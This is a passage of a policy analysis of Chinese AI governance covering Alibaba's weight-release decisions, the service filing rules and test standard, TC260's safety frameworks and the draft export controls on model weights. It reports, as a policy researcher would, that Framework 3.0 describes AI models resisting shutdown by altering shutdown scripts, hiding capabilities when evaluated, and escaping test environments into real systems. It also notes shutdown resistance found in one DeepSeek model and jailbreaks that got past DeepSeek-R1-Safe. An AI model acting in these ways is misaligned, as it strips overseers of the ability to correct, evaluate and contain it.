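The known government measures came too late to explain the early closures. Reuters reported the ministry's talks with developers in July 2026, about three months after Qwen3.6-Plus and ten months after Qwen3-Max. The draft export rules followed in October. TC260's warning about open models appeared in the same month as Qwen3-Max, but Alibaba had been keeping Max models closed since 2024, and it released Qwen3-Next as an open model that month.

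Officials could have spoken to Alibaba privately before the talks became known. In April 2026, Webster and others wondered whether Alibaba's closed model signaled a shift across the whole industry. After DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu kept publishing their models, he concluded that Alibaba had probably followed its own strategy. His reasoning is sound, but it doesn't rule out pressure on Alibaba alone. Alibaba had particular reason to listen to officials because it had gone through years of turmoil after its co-founder Jack Ma clashed with the Communist Party over regulation.

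Alibaba's actions after the talks make such pressure look weaker. Within weeks of taking part, it published the weights of the largest model it has ever opened. Zhang's article in the state newspaper Global Times presented the plan favourably, as a way to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers. If the ministry did ask Alibaba to stop opening its best models, it evidently did not insist.

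The case that the government's export proposal led Alibaba to withhold weights is stronger for Qwen4-Max. The day after its launch, Ding and Anderson reported that Chinese developers were reducing their models' offensive cyber abilities following the proposal, and the same report mentioned that Alibaba had not released the model's weights. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since Alibaba had opened its flagship in August, before any draft was public, but did not do so in November, after a draft had appeared. However, Ding and Anderson quote nobody from Alibaba or the government who says that the draft caused the decision.

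In July, Webster had suggested two signs to watch for: companies that used to open their top models releasing closed ones instead, and open models with government-required limits. Qwen4-Max matches the first, since its predecessor was available to download. Alibaba's removal of attack material resembles the second, but the model was closed, and there is no evidence that officials required the change.

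The timing also makes it uncertain whether the draft prompted the data filtering. Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November, at most six weeks after the draft, and training a model of this size from scratch usually takes longer. If Alibaba filtered the data before the main training, it must have decided to do so before the draft appeared, perhaps because of the summer talks or the summer's cyber incidents. If it filtered only the data for later training tasks, six weeks might have been enough. Alibaba has not said publicly at which stage it filtered the data.

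Alibaba is also selling Qwen4-Max abroad. Exame lists the United States, Germany and Japan among the places where it is available, although the draft rules could restrict the overseas deployment of leading models as well as their export for download. Alibaba may have judged that the draft did not cover the model, or that no rule was yet in force. A cautious company might keep a model closed for this reason alone: it could switch off a foreign service if the final rules required it, but it could never recall published weights.

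Commercial strategy is therefore the best explanation for the closures of September 2025 and spring 2026. For Qwen4-Max, the draft may have added to an existing commercial motive, but the evidence doesn't show whether Alibaba would have opened the model without the draft.

### How a closure for profit would differ from a kept promise

Outsiders cannot tell from a closed release alone whether Alibaba withheld a model's weights for safety or for commercial reasons. Suppose it builds a model that can guide an amateur through shutting down a hospital's network. The company might keep the weights closed to protect hospitals after its testers discover this ability, or it might never run the test and keep them closed because it wants customers to pay. In either case, outsiders would see no files on Hugging Face, a price list for the API and a launch statement describing the safeguards.

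The two companies would behave differently only when safety and profit conflicted. If a rival released the weights of a similar model and began to take Alibaba's users, the company that cared only about income might publish its own weights to win them back, while the company that had found the danger would keep its weights closed and lose customers. Zhipu and DeepSeek would need to know which kind of company Alibaba was before they relied on its restraint, because commercially motivated restraint could end with the next price war.

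August 2026 came close to being such a case. Moonshot's Kimi K3 threatened to draw users away from Alibaba, and Alibaba released the weights of its best model, Qwen3.8-Max. The model may have been safe enough to publish, so the release doesn't prove that Alibaba ignored a danger. If Alibaba had set a threshold in advance for how much help a model could give an attacker, outsiders could have compared Qwen3.8-Max with it.

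A threshold would need to predate the release decision. Otherwise, the company could choose one to justify what it already wanted to do. If Qwen4-Max scored far below its threshold in tests, even after testers trained it on attacks, safety would be a poor explanation for keeping it closed. If it scored above the threshold, safety would be a plausible reason, though Alibaba might also have had a commercial one.

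The most convincing evidence that Alibaba acted for safety reasons would be a profitable release that it gave up. Keeping the weights closed sacrifices little while Alibaba earns money from the same model online. It would lose revenue if it delayed the paid service, or if it withheld weights whose release would clearly bring in cloud customers. Alibaba put Qwen4-Max on sale five days after the preview, and no account mentions a delay for safety.

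Alibaba may have lost a little business by filtering attack data out of its models' training. Security companies pay for models that can simulate attacks on their clients' systems, and a model without attack training is less useful to them. The filtering is therefore better evidence of a motive beyond profit than the decision to withhold the weights, though it could as easily reflect the government's wishes as the company's own concern.

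The AIIA commitments, which Alibaba signed in December 2024, do not require a company to withhold weights, so even proof that Alibaba closed a model for safety reasons would not show that it was keeping a pledge. To connect a closure to the commitments, Alibaba would have to produce a risk baseline it had adopted under them and a record showing that the model failed to meet it.

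## Chinese rules on AI services and what they leave out

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, but they must complete a state procedure called the service filing before they open a chatbot to the Chinese public. The rules behind the filing are binding, unlike the Seoul and AIIA commitments. Officials wrote these rules mainly to control what chatbots tell people in China. The rules apply to services, so they probably don't cover a developer that only publishes weights.

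### Who must file, and how

The CAC and six other state bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the national image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. Providers must also prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property.

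The filing duty covers only services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under Article 17, their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, call these the core regulatory requirements for such products. A chatbot open to the public in China would normally need a filing, while a tool that a hospital runs only for its own staff would not.

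Concordia AI compares the "filing" process to a licensing regime. A company tests its model against a bank of questions and gives regulators access before launch so they can check the results themselves. Both the provincial cyberspace office and the national CAC must then approve the service. By the end of 2024 they had approved 302 services, 238 of them that year, or about 20 a month. If that pace held, the total would have passed 700 by the autumn of 2026.

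The penalties are milder than officials first proposed. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the April 2023 draft included fines and permanent termination of a service, but the final text dropped both. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first ask the company to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the violation is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Suspension would hurt a company that sells online access but would not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

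Officials can also rely on the companies that connect a service to its users. 解石坡 and 赵攀 describe how an app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, telling the developers that they lacked the licences required in China. Users don't need an app store to run a model on their own computers.

### What the scope clause means for an upload

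Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide content-generating services to the public in mainland China. Companies and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service are exempt. 段志超, 蔡克蒙 and 金今 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, explain that officials clarified this exemption after public comments on the draft. The exemption spared developers much of the compliance work during research and let companies use AI internally with less legal risk.

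On a plain reading of the rules, Zhipu would not need a filing to upload a new GLM model to Hugging Face. The files generate nothing until someone runs them, and the site is American. The technical standard used for the filing tests defines a provider as someone who offers a service through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A file download is neither, although "etc." leaves regulators some room to include it.

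| What happens | Who must file, on a plain reading |
|---|---|
| Zhipu opens a chatbot to the Chinese public | Zhipu |
| Zhipu uploads the model's weights to Hugging Face | Nobody |
| A Chinese start-up downloads them and opens its own public chatbot | The start-up |
| A Chinese hospital runs them for its own staff | Nobody |
| An American company sells access to American customers | Nobody |

This reading is an inference, since Article 2 doesn't mention weights. It fits Actualno's description of Chinese regulation, which is that it has mainly concerned public online services inside the country. The argument is weaker for a Chinese download site such as Alibaba's ModelScope, because the public in China can use it. For releases there, Zhipu could argue only that publishing files isn't a content-generating service.

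The exemption makes sense if the aim is political control. Anyone who uses downloaded weights to reach a large Chinese audience has to open a service, which triggers the filing duty. Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press, thinks officials are probably right to be confident about this, because identity checks and surveillance already cover the platforms where people could spread a message. The most capable models also need expensive hardware.

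The same design doesn't work for severe harm. Someone who uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network has no reason to offer the model to the public, so the filing duty doesn't apply to them, even if the hospital is in China.

### Thirty-one risks and a 90% pass rate

The test questions follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, set out in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) by SAMR, China's market regulator, and SAC, its standards administration. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, but it was written to support filings, so a company that ignored it would have trouble getting approval. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft it, but Zhipu did not.

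The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum test questions per type |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
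| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Inaccurate or unhelpful medical answers | 20 |

A company's question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the company must update it every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 concern socialist values or discrimination. The company can divide the rest among the groups as it likes. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, that covers socialist values and discrimination.

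To assess a model, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and check the answers by hand. They use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 more. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Another test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. Testers take at least 300 questions that it should refuse and 300 that it should answer. In samples of 300, it must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse every question about China.

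None of the 31 types specifically concerns cyberattack, biological weapons or loss of human control. Some, such as "endangering national security" and the catch-all for other illegal content, are broad enough to include dangerous instructions. A cautious company could add questions about hacking under those headings, but the standard doesn't require it to. According to Concordia AI, an earlier version, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), referred to long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and misuse in cyberattacks. The final list of 31 does not include those risks.

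The word *anquan* in the standard's Chinese title can mean either safety or security. CSET's translators usually chose "safety" because they judged that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse.

The test measures how often a model gives unacceptable answers, which has little to do with how much harm the model could help someone do. A hypothetical model that can guide an amateur through shutting down a hospital's network would pass if it gave acceptable answers to 950 of 1,000 questions about politics, prejudice and privacy. Another that is too weak to help any attacker would fail if it repeated ethnic stereotypes and gave only 880 acceptable answers. A 90% pass rate would also be far too low for questions about making a biological weapon, where one full answer might be enough.

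Several of the standard's other requirements depend on the provider staying in contact with the user. A provider must watch for people who repeatedly enter illegal requests and be ready to suspend their access. If a model runs on a customer's own device, the provider must activate it through official channels, send it updated keyword lists and fix its flaws when the device is online. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face and runs it offline has no such connection to Alibaba.

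### What "safe" means in DeepSeek-R1-Safe

In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University released DeepSeek-R1-Safe, an altered version of DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have taken part (Jackson, 2025, *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*). Huawei's cloud business and the university had both helped draft the standard.

The developers trained R1 further not to produce toxic speech, politically sensitive content or incitement to illegal acts. They reported that it blocked nearly 100% of 14 common types of threat. It was much weaker against jailbreaks such as role-playing and encoded requests. Jackson gives a success rate of just over 40% for these, which would mean that more than half of the jailbreaks worked if the figure is the share R1 blocked.

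The developers also reported that R1-Safe stayed within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge, mathematical reasoning and counterfactual reasoning. This is good for a Chinese company building a chatbot on R1, because the model loses little of its usefulness and should be easier to file with regulators. But the training aimed to change what the model would say while leaving its abilities intact. If R1 had been skilled at breaking into hospital networks, R1-Safe might have kept much of that skill despite its new refusals.

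Huawei and the university then published the new weights on several sites, including GitHub and ModelScope. Users can train the refusals away, and those who don't want them can download the original R1. The model is "safe" in the sense used in the Interim Measures, because it is less likely to produce output that gets a provider into trouble with the CAC, but this is not evidence that it is safe to publish.

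### How severe risks entered official documents

Chinese leaders were already concerned about more than content while regulators were building the filing system. Concordia AI reports that in July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, which it grouped with biological security and natural disasters. Two months later TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework discussed biological and cyber misuse and loss of control, and it recommended research on explaining models' decisions and a system for sharing incident reports. It was neither a formal standard nor a binding rule; AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) describes it as a set of principles and guidelines.

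Version 2.0 of the framework, which remained guidance, followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the first version's structure but refined the list of risks and introduced principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). TC260's warning about open weights dates from the same month.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI directs the state to support research, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article contains no test for developers and does not mention open weights or loss of control. It matters mainly as a legal basis for later rules.

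TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. It prepared the text under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes, companies and two bodies close to the regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the Chinese original of the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 presents loss of control as no longer a distant possibility. In the preface, it describes AI as beginning to improve itself and asks whether AI's speed and direction could escape human control. One of the five governing principles is to keep AI under human control at all times.

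A box in the text describes models that refused to stop after a shutdown instruction and changed or disabled the shutdown script. It also describes models that detected that they were being evaluated and hid their capabilities, and others that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems. Version 1.0 had already covered loss of control in general, but Actualno's claim that this was the first official warning of its kind may be true of resistance to shutdown.

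About a month later, Fangcun found the same shutdown behaviour in DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The framework described the problem but did not legally require DeepSeek to fix it.

TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards and users can't adjust them. With open models, it writes, users may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and nobody can update or repair every copy. This accurately explains why the release decision matters, but TC260 lists it as one of many weaknesses, along with bias, hallucination and foreign export controls. Under the governing principles, promoting AI innovation is the "first priority".

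华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reproduces a state television interview about the new version of the framework. The interviewer said that it draws red lines on downloading and using open-source models. A ban on certain uses could help officials punish a Chinese company that misuses a model, but it wouldn't stop DeepSeek from publishing a model, and foreign attackers would have little reason to obey it.

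The interviewer also described the framework as guidance, not mandatory law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, replied that regulators could still use it as a benchmark when supervising companies. For instance, an official handling a filing might ask how an agent responds to a shutdown instruction, even though the standard doesn't include that question.

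Guidance can also become law. By January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of possible standards, including ones on loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

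A mandatory standard would be a much bigger change than another version of the framework. Its effect on open weights would depend on who has to comply. If it applies only to companies that operate agents, Zhipu could publish a model and leave compliance to whoever builds an agent on it. If it also applies to the model's developer, Zhipu might have to test for loss of control before releasing the model.

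### How the rules do on four tests of substitution

| Question | Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 | Framework 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Do they cover severe harms? | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Do they apply when a developer publishes weights? | No, on a plain reading | They discuss open models, but only as guidance |
| Do they reach the strongest models and all domestic rivals? | Only through public services in China | They address the whole industry but bind nobody |
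| Can an outsider check compliance? | Regulators can test a service before launch | TC260 envisages company, third-party and official checks |

No document in the table both covers severe harms and binds developers. The binding rules mostly concern content, while the framework that covers cyberattacks and loss of control is voluntary.

The Interim Measures are strongest in their coverage of rival companies. They apply to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and also to Moonshot, which is not known to have signed the AIIA commitments. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid forbidden topics knows that its competitors must do the same to reach the Chinese public. Firms would want the same assurance from a pledge to hold back dangerous weights, but the state provides it only for services, and mainly for their content.

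The rules also allow stronger checks than either pledge, because regulators can try the model themselves before the public can. But a rival or a foreign government can learn little from their approval about severe risks that aren't tested under the standard.

The state's own tests also have gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Another official told 央广网 that the new approach would combine companies' own assessments with third-party verification and official spot checks. Neither official said these checks would apply to weights before publication.

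Chinese officials could check open-weight models for dangerous abilities by extending an existing procedure, in which a company submits a model before launch and waits for approval. They would need to add tests of those abilities, including tests with the model's refusals removed, and to require the procedure before a company uploads a model's weights as well as before it opens a service.

HK01's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* (2026) reprints a commentary from a social media account of the state broadcaster. Based on conversations with people in the industry, the commentary proposes that companies share basic abilities openly, share some frontier abilities only in part and put high-risk ones behind access controls. Developers would assess dangerous abilities before release and take some responsibility for altered versions afterwards. The commentary mainly defends open models against American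 criticism, but it also accepts these limits on them. Its proposals are not binding on anyone.

### Effects on the three firms' releases

The filing rules have probably influenced what the three firms' published models say. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. So a developer can't rely on a filter to pass the 90% test and has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers. If it then publishes the same weights, the published model keeps that political training. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in at release, which is consistent with the answers that Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave to China Media Project about Uyghur culture.

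Influence on the decision to publish is harder to establish. A company that wants to launch its chatbot and its weights on the same day might wait for the filing, even though publishing the weights doesn't require one. Such a delay would have nothing to do with severe risk. Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials accepted the risks, but officials could also have allowed the releases without a thorough assessment. They could not have learned from the filing tests whether any of these models could help someone attack a hospital.

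## Export controls on Chinese model weights

The service filing probably doesn't apply to a company that only uploads weights, but an export rule could, because people outside China can download the files from a public site. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) discussed such a rule with developers in the summer of 2026 and published a draft on 16 October. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of the largest or highest-ranked Chinese models, but it would get one almost automatically if it offered the weights free to everyone.

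### The talks of summer 2026

MOFCOM led the talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, took part. According to World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型* (2026), three people with knowledge of the meetings told Reuters that the officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including closed models and some open-weight ones. The limits might apply only to future models. The officials also discussed treating the leak or theft of core AI technology as an offence under national security law.

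United Daily News's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制* (2026) summarised a narrower Financial Times account from two participants. According to that account, MOFCOM was considering limits on foreign downloads of weights and on moving important training data abroad, but foreign customers would keep cloud access. It also wanted to stop Western companies from buying Chinese start-ups. Meta had agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a Chinese maker of AI agents, before regulators ordered the deal undone. Some companies objected that the stricter proposals would slow Chinese AI development and make it less competitive.

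Both accounts appeared in July, the month President Xi Jinping called for both open source and control. Xi did not say which should take priority when an open model is dangerous. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reported that MOFCOM cited the same two aims in explaining why the October draft adds AI technologies to the export list: keeping AI safe and controllable, and encouraging openness and sharing.

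### What Announcement 48 would control

China has kept a catalogue of export-controlled technologies since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

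MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the new draft as Announcement 48. Of its 40 proposed entries, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The AI entries include six prohibitions and 17 restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N). The entries that matter most to a model developer appear below, based on the summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the American law firm Akin.

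| Proposed rule | Technology |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI that generates and disguises malicious code, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Prohibited | Models that companies offer as services after training them on "core data" |
| Prohibited | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
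| Licence needed | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, above set benchmarks |
| Licence needed | Models that companies offer as services after training them on "important data" |
| Licence needed | Core technology of models above a threshold of training compute, size or world ranking |
| Licence needed | Agent technology for planning, using tools and working with other agents, above set thresholds |

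The remaining AI entries include chip design, software for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition and translation between Chinese and minority languages.

"Core technology" covers more than the finished weights. JT&N lists key checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), underlying source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A company could therefore need a licence to share its training methods with a foreign partner, even if it kept the model in China.

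### Any one threshold is enough

A model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

Press accounts have confused these conditions with the separate entry on important data. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times describes the rule as covering models that were trained on important data and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a company could avoid needing a licence for a huge model by keeping important data out of its training. The law firms Akin and JT&N treat the data rule as its own entry, and JT&N warns that a model outside that entry can still fall under the other one. The law firms' reading is safer because they worked through the annex entry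 by entry.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ calculations currently affects nobody. The most heavily trained Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the threshold, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. The same figure of 10²⁶ appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in a Californian law, and MOFCOM says it consulted international practice.

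Size catches models that compute misses. Most large Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which keeps training cheap. One Qwen3.8 version is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. If Alibaba had trained the model on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the sum would be:

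6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

That is well under the threshold. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and would easily exceed it.

By 20 October, ChinaTalk had counted four Chinese models with two trillion parameters or more: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. DeepSeek and Zhipu had none, although both had models near or above one trillion. A company could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion. Alibaba, however, announced plans in September for models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

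The ranking condition is the hardest to predict. According to ChinaTalk, the draft refers to rankings by leading test organisations and large industry platforms, in China or abroad, but doesn't name any. The measures include overall performance, performance on specialised tasks, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and the list is open-ended. A cheap, mediocre model could qualify on usage alone if enough people used it.

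Important data is information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to JT&N, the data entry does not cover a model trained on important data if that data is lawfully available to the public. Otherwise, the model is exempt only if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data used and the company meets further conditions. It must show that the important data did not substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technology in the field, that the company took the necessary security measures, and that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measured the share in tokens, 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training set would be 30 billion tokens, enough for a very large archive of hospital or power-grid records.

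### When publishing weights becomes an export

MOFCOM's export controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. When someone in Brazil sends questions to a model in Hangzhou, the weights stay in China. The ministry therefore excludes access through an API, app or website from the controls, even when exporting the model would require a licence.

| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Export of the technology? | Licence under the draft |
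|---|---|---|
| Online access to a model in China | No | None |
| A lightweight version on the customer's own device | No | None |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Yes | Automatic |
| Weights delivered privately to a foreign customer | Yes | Ordinary |
| Weights published for anyone to download | Yes | Automatic |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the rules | None |

Two provisions deal with open models. The first exempts technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. The second covers technology that a company is about to make public, and MOFCOM lists such releases among the exports that would qualify for automatic licences. A first upload is therefore an export. It takes place when the files first become available outside China, not when the company finishes training the model or opens an online service. After that, the weights are public and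 anyone may copy them without a licence.

An upload to Hugging Face easily fits this description, but a first release on a Chinese site such as ModelScope may not. Foreigners can download from the site, so MOFCOM could treat the release as an export. A company might argue, however, that the upload took place inside China and made the technology public, so copying the files to Hugging Face the next day needed no licence. MOFCOM's published answers don't settle the question.

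The ordinary licence procedure suits a sale between two companies, but someone who publishes weights has no foreign buyer and no contract to sign. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规* (2025), an exporter applies to the provincial commerce department and undergoes a technical review before signing a contract, then applies for the licence itself after signing.

MOFCOM promises that developers will be able to release open-source models almost as soon as they file ("即报即出"). If officials approve every filing automatically, the licence gives the state a record of each release but no real chance to prevent one. If they can question or delay an application, the process could become a review of the model. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* reports that Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute,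 said the practical meaning of the promise remained unclear.

The draft would, oddly, make it easier to publish a dangerous model's weights than to share them privately. To send the weights of a three-trillion-parameter model to one hospital in Germany, under a contract that forbids the hospital to share them, Alibaba would need an ordinary licence, with a technical review. If it published the same weights for anyone to use, including criminals, it would get the licence automatically.

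### Qwen4-Max under the draft rules

Alibaba's closed model Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. If the draft were already in force, Alibaba would first have to check whether a prohibition applied. Export would be prohibited, with no licence available, if the model had been trained on core data or was found to be an attack tool of the kind in the first entry, though Alibaba says it removed attack material from the training data.

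If neither prohibition applied, the model's size alone would make it restricted, so Alibaba wouldn't need to calculate the training compute or look up any rankings. The exemption for public technology wouldn't apply, because nobody outside the company has the weights. The model's open predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, is just as large but would be exempt because Alibaba published it in August.

Under the draft, the licence Alibaba needed would depend on how it distributed Qwen4-Max. It could sell access from data centres in China without a licence. It would need an automatic licence to copy the weights to its own data centre in Singapore, and an ordinary licence to give them to a foreign bank. If it later decided to publish the weights on Hugging Face, the upload would count as an export with an automatic licence, so the draft would not oblige Alibaba to keep the model closed.

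### A smaller model from Zhipu

Suppose Zhipu uses 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a successor to GLM-5.3 with 1.5 trillion parameters. The model would fall below the first two thresholds, so the outcome would depend on its ranking.

Zhipu might launch the model online and plan to publish the weights two weeks later, as it did with GLM-5.3. During those two weeks, customer requests could plausibly push the model into OpenRouter's top ten, since a Zhipu model ranked third there in November. If officials accept OpenRouter as a large industry platform, the model would by then be restricted, and Zhipu would need an automatic licence to upload the weights.

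If Zhipu had published the weights on launch day, the model might not have needed a licence, because it would have had no usage ranking yet and perhaps no ranking from outside testers. The ranking condition applies at the time of export, so a developer that pauses for safety checks is more likely to need a licence than one that publishes at once. This makes little difference while licences for open releases are automatic, but if MOFCOM later made them hard to get, the rule would give developers a reason to publish quickly.

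The cyber entries could matter more. If the new model finds software flaws well enough to meet the benchmarks, Zhipu needs a licence regardless of the model's size or ranking, and that licence would again be automatic for an open release. But if officials decided that the model's ability to write attacks made it a prohibited malicious-code technology, Zhipu could not publish the weights.

It is unclear whether that prohibition could cover a general-purpose model. JT&N suggests that officials may consider whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for sensitive targets. A program built to attack power stations would clearly be covered, but a general-purpose chatbot that can guide an amateur through shutting down a hospital's network might not be, although it could do similar damage. This is the most important question the final text could answer about severe harm, because the prohibition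 is the only part of the draft likely to stop the weights of a dangerous general-purpose model from being published.

### Registration since 16 October

Most of Announcement 48 is a proposal, but one duty took effect on publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty.

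etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) lists four events that trigger registration: a transfer of ownership abroad, permission for foreigners to use technology held in China, a change to a foreign owner or controller, and anything else MOFCOM specifies. The announcement gives intellectual property licences as an example of the second event, and JT&N adds the licensing of model weights. Publication under an open licence such as MIT appears to fit the second event too, because the licence also covers foreigners. The registration form also covers exports without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

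Companies must tell MOFCOM who is exporting and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and what it is worth. They decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the full ministry statement reprinted by IT之家. The published descriptions mention no requirement to submit test results for dangerous abilities. Officials don't learn from registration how dangerous a model is, but they do learn that a release is coming, which they don't learn from the service filing when a model is uploaded.

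On 22 October, a social media account of the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this an approval in its headline, but the quoted post describes a completed registration. MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and some forthcoming models, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the state account named no models, destinations or documents.

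DeepSeek registered even though it had no model with two trillion parameters at the time. It may have thought that one of its models met the ranking condition or another entry, such as the one on agents. It may also have been preparing a larger model, or have registered to be safe. Both companies finished the process within six days of the announcement, which is consistent with the promise of easy treatment for open releases. Officials could not have run demanding safety tests in that time unless they had started earlier.

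### Did the draft make new models weaker at hacking?

Ding and Anderson reported that in November 2026 Tencent released the model Hy4 after reducing its cyber abilities, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They present these changes, along with Alibaba's work on Qwen4-Max, as following the draft ban on exporting attack tools.

The draft gave developers that feared the prohibition a reason to weaken their models' attack skills, since they could then export the models legally. The changes also match the distinction between the draft's two cyber entries. The companies reduced offensive skills and improved defensive ones, and the draft prohibits attack tools but only restricts tools for finding flaws.

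The companies may have known about the draft long before it was published, which matters because a few weeks would be a short time to change a large model. Officials began work on it in the first half of 2026 and consulted leading companies before publication, according to the state broadcaster, as reported in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Two lawyers quoted there compared the draft with a version from several months earlier and found that the newer one reflected some of the companies' concerns. This weakens the objection that the draft came too late to affect Qwen4-Max, since Alibaba took part in the summer talks. Press reports of those talks don't name Tencent or Moonshot, though either may have attended.

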